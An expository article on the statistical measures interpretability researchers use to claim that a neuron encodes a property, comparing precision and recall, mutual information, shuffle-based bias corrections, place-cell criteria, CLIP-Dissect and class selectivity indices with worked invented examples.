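# Statistical criteria for saying that a neuron encodes a property

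## What it means to say that a neuron encodes a property

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by computing a long series of intermediate numbers. A neuron, or unit, is one of these numbers, which the network recomputes for each input. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how networks arrive at their outputs, often label a single neuron by saying that it encodes "dog", "French text" or "plural noun". They base the label on a statistical comparison between the neuron's values and the inputs that produced them. Researchers use several such comparisons, which often lead to different conclusions about the same neuron.

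A wrong label can matter outside the laboratory. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, imagine a network that predicts pneumonia from chest X-rays. Its developers believe that one neuron stands for lung opacity, but the neuron responds to markings specific to one hospital. A doctor who relied on the label would trust the prediction in the mistaken belief that the neuron had detected lung opacity.

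### Neurons, activations and properties

A neuron is a function f that takes an input x and returns a number f(x), called its activation. This definition is deliberately broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, count any scalar function of the input as a unit, which includes several things that an engineer would not call a neuron. A channel in an image network produces a grid of values, one for each region of the picture, and researchers usually take the average or the maximum to get a single number. A direction in activation space is a weighted sum of many neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a layer's activations as a set of new quantities called features, few of which are active at once, and each feature is also a unit. The same statistics apply to all these units.

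A property is a feature of the input that someone can mark present or absent. It too is a function, c(x), which is 1 if the input has the property and 0 if it does not. Yan and colleagues let c(x) be a probability between 0 and 1, which is convenient when another model marks the inputs instead of a human annotator. To compare f with c, a researcher needs a test dataset, which is a collection of inputs with known activations and known properties. (Papers often call the property a "concept" and the test dataset a "probing dataset".) The researcher then scores each candidate property by how closely it matches the neuron on the test dataset, and the best match becomes the neuron's label.

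Yan and colleagues observe that this labelling procedure is roughly the reverse of machine learning. It searches for a human category that fits a fixed neuron, rather than training a network to fit a fixed human category. The search always returns the best candidate on the list, even if every candidate is poor.

### Polysemantic neurons

Many neurons have no single good label because they respond to several unrelated properties. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) describes three of the cases that Dreyer and colleagues found in 2024 in ResNet50, an image classifier. Neuron 1929 in the network's penultimate layer activated strongly on lipstick and on wild boars. Neuron 1506 activated on clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks, and neuron 696 on hedge mazes and toy-sized terriers.

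Language models also have neurons that respond to several unrelated things. OpenAI researchers had described neuron 3815 in layer 47 of the language model GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic", meaning that it might respond to only one thing. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the neuron using a method that takes 1,000 text excerpts from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, sorts them by meaning into five clusters and has a language model describe each cluster. The descriptions for this neuron included quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. The evidence that it responds to several things is how little these descriptions have in common, not how many there are, since the method produces five for every neuron.

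Superposition is the usual explanation for polysemantic neurons, which respond to several properties. A network with more properties to store than neurons gives each property a direction that overlaps slightly with the others, so a single neuron helps represent several. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, argue that some apparent polysemanticity comes instead from words with several meanings. A neuron that activates both for a bank that lends money and for the bank of a river looks polysemantic, but it may just respond to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa compared activations on pairs of sentences, using 407 ambiguous words and nine language models. In every model, two sentences that shared a word but not its meaning produced more similar activations than two sentences that shared a meaning but not the word. Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic therefore depends partly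 on which properties the researcher chose to label.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, describes how the field has moved toward features as its unit of study, partly because of polysemantic neurons. The difficulty with labels remains. Ait Hou and Hwa inspected a sparse autoencoder feature in GPT-2 that was automatically labeled "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale" but was active on 47.5% of all their inputs.

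### Four claims behind one verb

A researcher who says that a neuron encodes a property may be making any of several claims. One is that the neuron's activation carries information about the property, so knowing the activation reduces uncertainty about whether the property is present. Another is that the neuron detects the property, which means it is active on inputs that have the property and silent on the rest, so its activity alone can serve as a signal. A third is that the property is readable, which means a probe, a small classifier trained for the purpose, can predict it from the neuron's activation or, more often, from the activations of many neurons together. Readability does not require detection, since a probe for dogs can also use a neuron that goes quiet when a dog appears.

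The claim of use is that later parts of the network depend on the neuron's value, and that they do so because of the property. Information, detection and readability instead concern the relation between the neuron and the input, and each can hold without use.

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses a printed map of Toronto to illustrate what it means to carry information. The map carries information about the city's streets and about the type of ink available at the factory that printed it, but a driver navigating by the map doesn't use the information about the ink. Similarly, a neuron that correlates with one property of the input will usually correlate, more weakly, with many others.

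A neuron can detect a property without the network using that neuron's signal. Suppose a neuron is active on every picture of a dog and on nothing else, and all its outgoing weights are set to zero. It is still a perfect detector, but it cannot affect anything downstream. The evidence from trained networks is less clear. In GPT-2, Ait Hou and Hwa identified neurons that respond consistently to one particular word, and found that 67% of them did not distinguish between the word's senses. They then ablated 142 neurons that did not distinguish between senses, replacing each neuron's activation with a fixed or unrelated value. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, changed by less than 0.2 on sentences with either sense, which was less than when they ablated randomly chosen neurons. This result is only suggestive, because the ablated neurons only partly overlap with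 the word detectors, and other neurons may carry the same signal.

The neurons from which a property is easiest to read overlap with the neurons a model relies on, but the two sets are not the same. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) studied M-BERT, a multilingual language model that represents each word with 768 neurons per layer. They used several methods to rank the neurons by importance for grammatical attributes such as tense and number. One ranking, derived from a probe that assumes activations follow a bell curve, picked the best small sets of neurons for a classifier to read. But when they altered the top-ranked neurons, this ranking usually had less effect on the model's word predictions than a simple ranking based on differences in mean activation. For Spanish number in layer 12, altering 80 neurons from the simple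 ranking produced the right word in the wrong number in 40% of predictions. The probe's ranking reached 16%, with 140 neurons.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar case from neuroscience. Researchers could decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object.

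Use is also the hardest of the four to test. Antverg and Belinkov set to zero the 50 neurons that their simple ranking placed highest for Spanish gender in layer 2, and the model made errors in only 1% of its predictions. When they instead shifted 50 neurons from the same ranking toward the average for the opposite gender, errors rose to 49%, and in 37% of predictions the model got the word right but the gender wrong. Someone who saw only the first result would have concluded that the model did not use those neurons. A large effect can also mislead. If a neuron responds to lipstick and to wild boars, ablating it may damage the network's output only on pictures of boars. The damage would show that the neuron matters, but it would not support the label "lipstick".

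### Harding's criteria and the possibility of error

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked what makes an internal state a representation of something, as opposed to a mere correlate of it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, brings their answers to language models in the form of three criteria. They apply to a pattern of activations, meaning all the activations that a component takes over the inputs of some task:

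- Information: the pattern bears information about the property.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activations on some input to misrepresent the property.

Harding presents these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, and attaches an experiment to each. For information the experiment is a probe that succeeds on inputs outside its training set. (A probe's error puts a lower bound on the information present, so on this account readability serves as the test of information.)

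To test whether a model uses information about a property, the experimenter removes that information from the activations, leaves everything else as it was, and checks that performance gets worse in the expected way. For example, suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children" and puts 99% of its probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If an intervention on grammatical number moves the split to 50–50, that is evidence that the model uses number. If the intervention instead leads the model to put 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", performance may have dropped, but the intervention changed tense, not number.

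The test for misrepresentation starts with an error the model makes. Harding supposes that the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and that a researcher attributes the error to activations that represent "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher then shifts those activations toward "noun". If the diagnosis is right, BERT should now rate the sentence as more grammatical. Harding includes the criterion because people want to explain why models fail as well as why they succeed, and a representation that could never be wrong could not help explain the failures.

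Yetman objects that misrepresentation need not be on the list. A driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will fail reliably, while one who keeps to the highways will do well with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways. So a representation's accuracy or inaccuracy explains success or failure only together with an account of how the system uses it. Yetman adds that knowledge is a representational state that cannot be false. His own account has four conditions, which he takes to be jointly sufficient: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour.

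The map examples weaken Harding's reason for the criterion more than the criterion itself, since both maps could be wrong about Toronto, and one of them is. Harding had already allowed that misrepresentation typically, though not always, harms performance. The point about knowledge is a better argument against making misrepresentation a strict requirement, but it concerns the mental states of whole persons, whereas Harding's subject is components of systems. Other philosophers have kept the idea. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, treats the possibility of misrepresentation as a core mark of the kind of representation that theories of cognition set out to explain. Wu also adds a requirement that Harding does not make, that the error count as a failure within the system's own organisation and not only to an observer.

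Suppose a neuron labeled "dog" activates on a photograph of a wolf. The activation may be an error, or the label may be wrong and the neuron responds to dog-like animals, in which case there was no error. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) discuss the same choice for a whole network in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. If a simple algorithm describes the network with a few exceptions, someone can always write a more complicated algorithm that fits the exceptions too, so that none of them count as errors. To call the wolf activation an error, a researcher needs some reason to prefer the simpler description, such as better predictions on new inputs.

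### The two-by-two table

Measuring how often a neuron is active on inputs with a given property requires deciding when the neuron counts as "active". The usual method is to set a threshold. Yan and colleagues, for instance, treat the top 5% of activations as active and the rest as silent. Every input in the test dataset then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether the neuron is active and whether the input has the property.

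| | Property present | Property absent |
|---|---|---|
| **Neuron active** | both present | active only |
| **Neuron silent** | property only | neither |

If each cell holds a share of the test dataset, the four shares add up to 1, and three quantities follow from them:

- Base rate = both present + property only. This is the share of all inputs that have the property.
- Precision = both present ÷ (both present + active only). Of the inputs that activate the neuron, this is the share that have the property.
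- Recall = both present ÷ (both present + property only). Of the inputs that have the property, this is the share that activate the neuron.

Some papers swap the names "precision" and "recall". *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, by Oikarinen and colleagues, does so, while the paper by the same three researchers with Yan as first author defines the terms as above. Both usages are correct, because the names depend on which variable is treated as the prediction and which as the truth. If the neuron's activity is used to predict the property, an activation without the property is a false alarm and lowers precision. If the label is used to predict the neuron's activity, that same activation is a miss and lowers recall. Oikarinen and colleagues call the first framing classification and the second simulation.

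Oikarinen and colleagues give an example with six test pictures, which show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron is active only on the dogs and the cat. For the label "animal", precision as defined above is 1, because everything that activates the neuron is an animal, and recall is 0.5, because only half the animals activate it. The paper reports the reverse, a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5. The safe way to tell which measure a paper means is to check whether it divides by the number of active inputs or by the number of inputs with the property.

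### Example neurons A and B

We compare the statistics using two neurons simulated by Yan and colleagues. One represents an ordinary property, and the other represents a rare property, such as one defined by a very fine-grained label.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Both present | 0.03 | 0.0009 |
| Active only | 0.02 | 0.0491 |
| Property only | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Neither | 0.93 | 0.9499 |
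| Share of inputs that activate the neuron | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Base rate | 0.05 | 0.001 |
| Precision | 0.6 | 0.018 |
| Recall | 0.6 | 0.9 |

In a test dataset of 100,000 inputs, neurons A and B are each active on 5,000. Of the inputs that activate neuron A, 3,000 have its property, but another 2,000 inputs with that property don't activate it. Neuron B is active on 90 of the 100 inputs that have its property, but more than 98% of the inputs that activate it don't have the property.

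Whether B deserves its label depends on the claim being made. B is a poor detector, because an input that activates it has the property with a probability of only 0.018. But B's activity does carry information about the property, since that probability is eighteen times the base rate of 0.001. For A, the probability rises twelvefold, from 0.05 to 0.6. The table doesn't show whether the rest of the network uses either neuron's activity. If every weight leading out of A were set to zero, all the numbers in A's column would stay the same.

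## Mutual information

Mutual information, a quantity from information theory, measures how much a neuron's activity reveals about a property. Neuroscientists have applied it to living neurons for decades.

### From entropy to mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty, in bits. For a property with base rate p, the entropy is

H(c) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

If half the inputs have a property, its entropy is 1 bit. A rare property has much lower entropy because guessing "absent" is nearly always right. A's property, with a base rate of 0.05, has an entropy of 0.286 bits, and B's property, with a base rate of 0.001, has an entropy of 0.0114 bits.

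Mutual information is the average amount of this uncertainty that goes away once the neuron's activity is known:

I(f; c) = H(c) − H(c | f)

Here H(c | f) is the entropy that remains, averaged over the inputs where the neuron is active and those where it is silent. When neuron A is active, its property has a probability of 0.6, which leaves 0.971 bits of entropy. When A is silent, the probability is 0.021, which leaves 0.147 bits. A is active on 5% of inputs, so the average is 0.05 × 0.971 + 0.95 × 0.147 = 0.188 bits, and the mutual information is 0.286 − 0.188 = 0.098 bits. The same calculation for B gives 0.0034 bits.

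An equivalent formula adds up one term for each cell of the two-by-two table:

I(f; c) = Σ P(f, c) log₂ [P(f, c) ÷ (P(f) P(c))]

If the neuron and the property are independent, every logarithm is zero and so is the total.

Mutual information can't exceed the property's entropy, so dividing it by that entropy gives a score between 0 and 1. A and B have almost the same score.

| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
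|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the property | 0.286 bits | 0.0114 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.098 bits | 0.0034 bits |
| As a share of the property's entropy | 34% | 30% |
| As a share of the neuron's entropy | 34% | 1.2% |
| Precision | 0.6 | 0.018 |

B's score of 30% is justified. When B is silent, the chance that the property is present falls to 1 in 9,500, and the 5% of inputs that activate B contain 90% of all cases. But the score doesn't measure how much of the neuron's own activity is related to the property. Dividing by the neuron's entropy instead, which is 0.286 bits for both neurons, does measure this, and B's score drops to 1.2%. A normalised score therefore means little unless the researcher also reports which entropy was the divisor.

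### Sign, correlated properties and joint codes

Mutual information doesn't show whether a neuron becomes more or less active when the property appears. If the two rows of A's table are swapped, so that the neuron is silent wherever it used to be active and active wherever it used to be silent, its mutual information is still 0.098 bits. Timme and Lapish (2018), in *A Tutorial for Information Theory in Neuroscience*, make the same point about pairs of neurons. A shared 0.05 bits shows that their activities are related, but not whether one excites or inhibits the other. Finding the direction requires another statistic, such as a comparison of mean activations.

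Mutual information is also positive for any property that is correlated with the one the neuron responds to. Suppose a neuron is active exactly when a picture contains a dog lead. If half the pictures contain a lead, and dogs appear in 80% of those and in 20% of the rest, the neuron carries 0.28 bits of information about whether a picture contains a dog.

The usual remedy is conditional mutual information, which measures what the neuron adds about a property once a third variable, z, is already known:

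I(f; c | z) = H(c | z) − H(c | f, z)

With "lead" as z, the neuron's information about dogs falls to zero. This is only a partial remedy, because someone has to think of leads and mark them in the test dataset. Conditioning can also create information. Timme and Lapish describe two independent fair coins and a third that shows heads if either of the others does, and tails otherwise. The first two have zero bits of mutual information, but 0.19 bits given the third. The same can happen when a researcher builds a test dataset only from examples that have at least one of two unrelated properties.

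A neuron can carry no information about a property on its own but be informative when combined with another neuron. Suppose two neurons are each active on half the inputs, independently of each other, and a property is present only when exactly one of them is active (an exclusive-or). Each neuron alone carries zero bits about the property, because knowing its state leaves the probability of the property at 50%. Together they carry 1 bit, because knowing both states determines whether the property is present. A researcher who scores neurons one at a time would discard both. Scoring every pair is possible in a layer of 768 neurons, which has 294,528 pairs, but the same layer has more than 75 million triples.

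Partial information decomposition is an attempt to analyze such cases. *Sampling bias corrections for discrete and Gaussian partial information decompositions* (Lorenz, Engel and colleagues, 2026) describes the information that two neurons jointly carry as the sum of four parts: the redundant information that both carry, the unique information that each carries, and the synergy that only the combination carries. In the exclusive-or, the whole bit is synergy. Researchers still disagree about how to define the parts. Timme and Lapish give a case with four possible stimuli in which one neuron separates stimuli 0 and 2 from 1 and 3, and the other separates 0 and 1 from 2 and 3. The original definition counts 1 bit as redundant, even though the two neurons divide the stimuli differently.

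### Upward bias in small samples

Estimates of mutual information from a limited test dataset are too high on average. By chance, a neuron will be active a little more often on some classes of input than on others, and the formula counts these accidents as information. The estimate can never fall below zero, so for an unrelated neuron the errors don't cancel out. When the number of inputs N is large, the excess is approximately

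(rows − 1)(columns − 1) ÷ (2N ln 2) bits

where the rows and columns are those of the table of counts. For a two-by-two table and 1,000 inputs this is only 0.0007 bits, which is negligible next to A's score but is about a fifth of B's.

The excess grows quickly with the number of bins and classes. With 20 bins instead of two, 10 classes of input and 1,000 inputs, it is 19 × 9 ÷ (2 × 1,000 × 0.693), or about 0.12 bits. A neuron unrelated to the classes would on average score higher than A's true 0.098 bits. Based on informal discussions with other researchers, Timme and Lapish suggest more than ten observations for each combination of states, which means more than 2,000 inputs for the 200 combinations here.

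Finer bins can look like an improvement when they only add bias. *An information theoretic method to resolve millisecond-scale spike timing precision* describes information estimates that kept rising with the number of bins, with no plateau to mark the limit of real precision. Information in joint codes is even harder to estimate. In simulations, Lorenz and colleagues found that the bias is much larger for synergy than for redundancy, so researchers looking for cooperating neurons in a small dataset will tend to find them whether or not they exist.

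The standard correction uses shuffled data. The researcher randomly reassigns the property labels among the inputs, which breaks any real link to the neuron but preserves the base rate and how often the neuron is active. Whatever information remains is an estimate of the bias. The researcher repeats the shuffle, perhaps 100 times, and subtracts the average:

I(corrected) = I(measured) − average I(shuffled)

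The same shuffles provide a significance test, but researchers use different thresholds. *Information theoretic measures of neural and behavioural coupling predict representational drift* counts a neuron as tuned to a behaviour if its mutual information exceeds the values from 95% of 1,000 shuffles. *Bursting Neurons in the Hippocampal Formation Encode Features of LFP Rhythms* requires the mutual information to exceed the largest value from 100 shuffles.

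Subtraction can overcorrect, making the estimate of information too low. *Adaptation towards scale-free dynamics improves cortical stimulus discrimination* reports a slight underestimate when the true information is high, and studies of the hippocampus show that the error can be much larger for neurons that are rarely active. For an artificial network, running more inputs is often an easier solution.

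### Spatial information and place cells

Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus that fire when an animal is in a particular location. To identify them, neuroscientists often use an index called spatial information:

SI = Σ pᵢ (rᵢ ÷ r̄) log₂(rᵢ ÷ r̄)

Here pᵢ is the share of time the animal spends in location i, rᵢ is the cell's firing rate there and r̄ is its overall average rate. The index is in bits per spike. Sheintuch, Rubin and Ziv (2022) explain in *Bias-free estimation of information content in temporally sparse neuronal activity* that multiplying the index by the cell's firing rate approximates the rate of mutual information if spikes follow Poisson statistics and the time bins are very short.

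The example neurons show how the index differs from normalised mutual information. With "property present" and "property absent" as the two locations, A scores 1.65 bits per activation and B scores 0.05. The scores differ this much because the index includes only the information from a neuron's activations, not from its inactivity. For the same reason, it doesn't measure recall, so a neuron that is active on one dog picture in a thousand and on nothing else would get the highest possible score for "dog".

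Rare activity also inflates the index. Sheintuch and colleagues recorded from the hippocampus of nine mice running along a track, and the place cells were active in fewer than 1% of time bins. Some cells without significant place tuning scored higher than cells with it. In simulations where the true values were known, the uncorrected index was too high by 0.26 bits per spike on average, and subtracting the shuffled value made it too low by 0.21. Shuffling scatters a place cell's activity over more locations than the cell covers, so the shuffled value overestimates the bias. They instead computed the real and shuffled indices at two sample sizes, assumed that the true bias is a fixed multiple of the shuffled bias, and solved for the multiple. This reduced the average error to −0.04.

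Even with a perfect estimate, a researcher would still have to decide whether information is the right criterion for a place cell. Grijseels, Shaw and colleagues (2021), in *Choice of method of place cell classification determines the population of cells*, compared four criteria on the same recordings. They imaged the hippocampus of four mice over eight sessions as the mice ran through a virtual corridor 200 cm long, and classified every cell by each method:

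| Method | What a place cell must do | Share of cells accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Have spatial information in the top 5% of its own shuffles | 47.0% |
| Peak | Have a peak of activity in the top 1% of its own shuffles | 34.5% |
| Stability | Keep the same activity map in both halves of the session, judged against other cells | 16.5% |
| Combination | Meet several thresholds for the width, strength and reliability of its response | 3.9% |

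Only 1.1% of cells passed all four tests. The Information and Peak methods agreed on 28.7% of cells, and were the only pair whose overlap was significantly larger than chance. Grijseels and colleagues conclude that groups using different methods study largely independent populations of cells. This may be slightly overstated, because the Peak and Stability methods shared 11.1% of cells, about twice the 5.7% expected from multiplying their average rates, and the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059) with only eight sessions. The disagreement is still large. Cells accepted by the Stability or Combination method carried no more spatial information, on average, than the cells those methods rejected.

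Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a place cell. A cell whose activity rises steadily along the corridor carries a good deal of information about position but has no preferred location. Other cells passed the Peak and Information tests but failed the Stability test because they changed their preferred location partway through a session. The results also depended on technical choices such as the shuffling method. The Combination method accepted 3.9% of cells with its own shuffling and 14.8% when Grijseels and colleagues used the Peak method's shuffling instead.

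Grijseels and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated populations of 20 place cells and 80 random cells. The Peak and Information methods found nearly all the place cells and wrongly accepted about 1% and 5% of the random cells, respectively, as expected from their thresholds. They recommend the Peak method for most purposes, but the simulations support that advice only for cells that resemble the simulated ones. In a more varied simulated population, the cells selected by all four methods overlapped more than expected by chance, which did not happen with real cells.

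### Pointwise mutual information in CLIP-Dissect

Some studies of artificial networks use plain mutual information. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) computes it between each neuron's spikes and the class of the input in a spiking network, an artificial network whose neurons are either on or off. It computes one value for all classes together and one for each class against the rest. Only the class-by-class values can support a label such as "dog", since a neuron may carry a lot of information about the class without singling any one out. In the same network, neurons with more connections tended to carry more information, especially between the last layers. Morcos and colleagues used ablation to test the separate question of whether a network depends on its most informative neurons.

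Automatic labelling methods more often use pointwise mutual information, which takes the logarithm from a single cell of the table. For an active neuron and a present property it is log₂(precision ÷ base rate). A scores log₂ 12 = 3.58 and B scores log₂ 18 = 4.17, so this measure prefers B. It rewards a label for being rare. A weighted version tones this down by multiplying the base-rate term by a number λ:

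log₂(precision) − λ log₂(base rate)

With λ at 0.6, A scores 1.86 and B scores 0.18. B overtakes A only when λ is above about 0.9.

*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) adapts the weighted version to label neurons in image networks without human annotation. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to estimate how well each of 20,000 common English words fits each image. For each neuron, it takes the images that activate the neuron most and calculates the probability that a word fits all of them. It then subtracts a penalty for words that also fit the top images of other neurons in the layer, and labels the neuron with the highest-scoring word. A "soft" variant uses the top 100 images and gives lower-ranked images slightly less weight.

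Oikarinen and Weng checked the labels on the final layer of ResNet-50, where each neuron stands for a known class. With the 1,000 class names as candidates, the soft variant chose the right name for 95.0% of neurons, the basic version for 87.0%, and cosine similarity, a simpler measure of match, for 15.9%. The basic version's result may be slightly inflated, because the researchers chose its settings by how well they worked on final-layer neurons of this network. Accuracy also depended heavily on the test images. With images from CIFAR-100, a dataset that contains no dogs or birds, the soft variant's accuracy fell to 46.2%. Hidden neurons have no known correct labels, but in a check of 500 chosen at random, the description was a good match for 65.5%.

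Oikarinen and colleagues later ran a sanity check on the weighted measure. They marked the property as present on randomly chosen extra inputs until the number of marked inputs doubled, which should lower the score of a correct label. On real neurons, the score fell noticeably in only 59% of cases, below the 90% needed to pass. They rated the measure borderline because it passed with some settings and failed with others.

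### Salience and selectivity in TabPFN

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) builds two further measures on mutual information. A "grandmother cell" is a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one concept, such as one's grandmother. Knauer and Rodner looked for such neurons in TabPFN, a model trained in advance to make predictions from tables of data, using records from a hospital emergency department. The properties were diagnostic codes, and the 2,304 neurons came from the model's 12 layers.

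For each code, Knauer and Rodner ranked all the neurons by mutual information. A neuron's salience for a code is −ln(q), where q is the share of neurons that score at least as high. With 2,304 neurons, the top neuron's salience is ln 2,304 = 7.74. A neuron's selectivity for a code is its salience for that code divided by the sum of its saliences for all codes, so its selectivity would approach 1 if it stood out for that code alone.

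They then picked the neuron and code with the best balance of the two measures on each of four prediction tasks:

| Prediction task | Code | Salience | Selectivity | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer to intensive care | Congenital malformations | 6.13 | 0.73 | 0.000002 |
| Hospitalisation | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.62 | 0.006 |
| Death in hospital | Transport accidents | 5.80 | 0.53 | 0.89 |
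| Critical outcome | Transport accidents | 7.74 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Two of the four pairs were statistically significant after correction for the number of pairs searched. Knauer and Rodner describe the selectivity as moderate and report no grandmother cells. The neurons found by their search scored higher on both measures than neurons chosen by trained probes. This comparison is weak evidence, because the search selected neurons for high values of those measures and the probes did not.

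Salience is hard to interpret because it depends only on rank. For each code, some neuron has to rank first, even if no neuron carries more than a trace of information about it, and Knauer and Rodner report no values in bits. A salience of 6.13 means that the neuron ranked fifth out of 2,304. Selectivity, as Knauer and Rodner acknowledge, depends on how many codes are on the list. A neuron that ranks first for one code and exactly in the middle for 23 others has a selectivity of 0.33. If the list had only ten codes, the same neuron would score 0.55.

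The significance test also assumes that scores are independent across neurons and across codes, although neurons in one layer share their inputs and many diagnoses occur together. A score is also weak evidence of what a neuron represents. Knauer and Rodner suggest that the "transport accidents" neuron in the hospitalisation task may respond to signs of a chest injury, because its activations were related to low blood oxygen and case urgency. But the first input feature they list for it is the number of hospital stays in the previous three months, which has no obvious connection with a road accident.

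## Activation frequency and differences in mean activation

A simpler approach than mutual information is to compare how often, or how strongly, a neuron is active on inputs with and without the property. Unlike mutual information, the difference also shows whether the neuron is more or less active when the property is present. Researchers have used such comparisons to look for neurons specific to French, Chinese and other languages.

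### Four measures

A neuron's activation probability for a category is the share of that category's inputs on which the neuron is active:

p(k) = P(f(x) > t | x belongs to category k)

Here t is the firing threshold. The categories can be "property present" and "property absent", or a longer list such as seven languages. With a longer list, researchers often condense the probabilities into an entropy. They divide each probability by the sum of them all, which gives shares q(k) that add up to 1, and compute

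H = −Σ q(k) log₂ q(k)

This entropy measures how evenly a neuron's activity is spread over the categories. It is zero if the neuron is active in only one category and highest if the neuron is equally active in all of them.

The other two measures use the mean activation on inputs with the property, μ_class, and on all other inputs, μ_rest:

difference of means = μ_class − μ_rest

class selectivity index = (μ_class − μ_rest) ÷ (μ_class + μ_rest)

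In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) adapted the index from neuroscience and applied it to image networks. For each neuron, they used the class with the highest mean activation as "the class". The index is 0 if the neuron has the same mean activation for every class and 1 if it is active for only one.

The tables for neurons A and B record only whether the neuron is active, so we count an active neuron as 1 and a silent one as 0. The mean activation then equals the activation probability.

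| | Neuron A | Neuron B |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probability, property present | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Activation probability, property absent | 0.021 | 0.049 |
| Entropy over the two categories | 0.21 bits | 0.29 bits |
| Difference of means | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Precision | 0.6 | 0.018 |

By the index, both neurons are highly selective. By the difference of means, B is the better neuron, although 98% of its activations are false alarms. (The entropy adds nothing here, because with two categories it can be calculated from the index.)

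The measures do not reflect how common B's false alarms are because each mean is taken within one group, so the group's size has no effect. B is active on only 4.9% of the inputs that lack its property, but those inputs outnumber the ones that have it by 999 to 1.

If half the inputs had the property, B's precision would be 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.049) = 0.95, and its index would still be 0.90. For a neuron that is either on or off, precision in such a dataset is always (1 + index) ÷ 2. The index therefore describes how well a neuron would detect a property that half of all inputs had. That is reasonable when comparing two languages using equal amounts of text, but misleading for a rare property. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) reported in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* that the index gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity in the image network AlexNet.

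The index can also be low for an informative neuron. Morcos and colleagues point out that a neuron with a little information about every class would have a low score. They found that batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, lowered the class selectivity of individual units but raised their mutual information with the class.

### Firing thresholds and extreme frequencies

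Activation probability depends on the threshold, sometimes heavily. *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) describes a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that counts as active on 70.9% of tokens (words or pieces of words) at a threshold of 0.1 in either direction, but on 11.3% at a threshold of 1.0. The neuron's activations form two clusters, a large one near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. Balogh chose 1.0 because few activations fall between the clusters. Many neurons have no such gap, so any threshold for them is somewhat arbitrary.

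A neuron that is almost always active can't have a high index. If it is active on 95% of the inputs without a property, the index is at most (1 − 0.95) ÷ (1 + 0.95) = 0.026. But Balogh describes seven neurons that are each active on more than 75% of tokens and are still strongly selective for some classes of token.

Neurons that are almost never active have the opposite problem: they can get a perfect score by luck. Suppose a neuron is active on only three tokens in a sample drawn equally from seven languages. The chance that all three come from the same language, which would make the entropy zero, is 1 in 49. In a model with 352,000 neurons, if a tenth were active this rarely, about 700 would look perfectly specific to one language.

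Using mean activations requires no threshold, but the index then works only if activations are never negative. The networks Morcos and colleagues studied met this requirement, but many language models use activation functions that also produce small negative values. If a neuron's mean is 0.3 with the property and −0.2 without it, the index is 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, which is meaningless on a scale from 0 to 1.

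### Spread and ordinary level

A difference of means is hard to interpret without knowing how much the neuron's activation usually varies. The usual measure of this spread is the standard deviation. Dividing by it gives a standardised difference, which can change the ranking of neurons completely, as three more invented neurons show:

| | Neuron C | Neuron D | Neuron E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean with the property | 0.9 | 14 | 0.42 |
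| Mean without the property | 0.4 | 8 | 0.02 |
| Ordinary spread | 0.1 | 8 | 0.8 |
| Difference of means | 0.5 | **6** | 0.4 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.38 | 0.27 | **0.91** |
| Difference ÷ spread | **5** | 0.75 | 0.5 |

D has the largest difference of means only because all its activations are large. E has the highest index because it is close to zero on most inputs, so even a small rise in its mean is a large proportional increase. Only C separates inputs with the property well from inputs without it. If C's activations follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, an input with the property will activate C more strongly than an input without it in more than 99.9% of comparisons. For D, the figure is 70%.

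Standardising the difference in means doesn't solve the problem of rare properties. Neurons A and B are both active on 5% of inputs, so they have the same standard deviation, 0.218. Their standardised differences are 2.7 and 3.9, so B still ranks higher.

A neuron's ordinary activation can also depend on a token's type or position in the text. Suppose a neuron doesn't respond to the property, but has a mean activation of 2 on punctuation and 0.5 on everything else. If punctuation makes up 40% of the tokens with the property and 10% of those without it, the means are 1.1 and 0.65. The difference of 0.45 comes entirely from punctuation and disappears when the researcher compares punctuation only with punctuation. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) therefore measures each neuron's ordinary mean and spread separately for each token type and part of the prompt.

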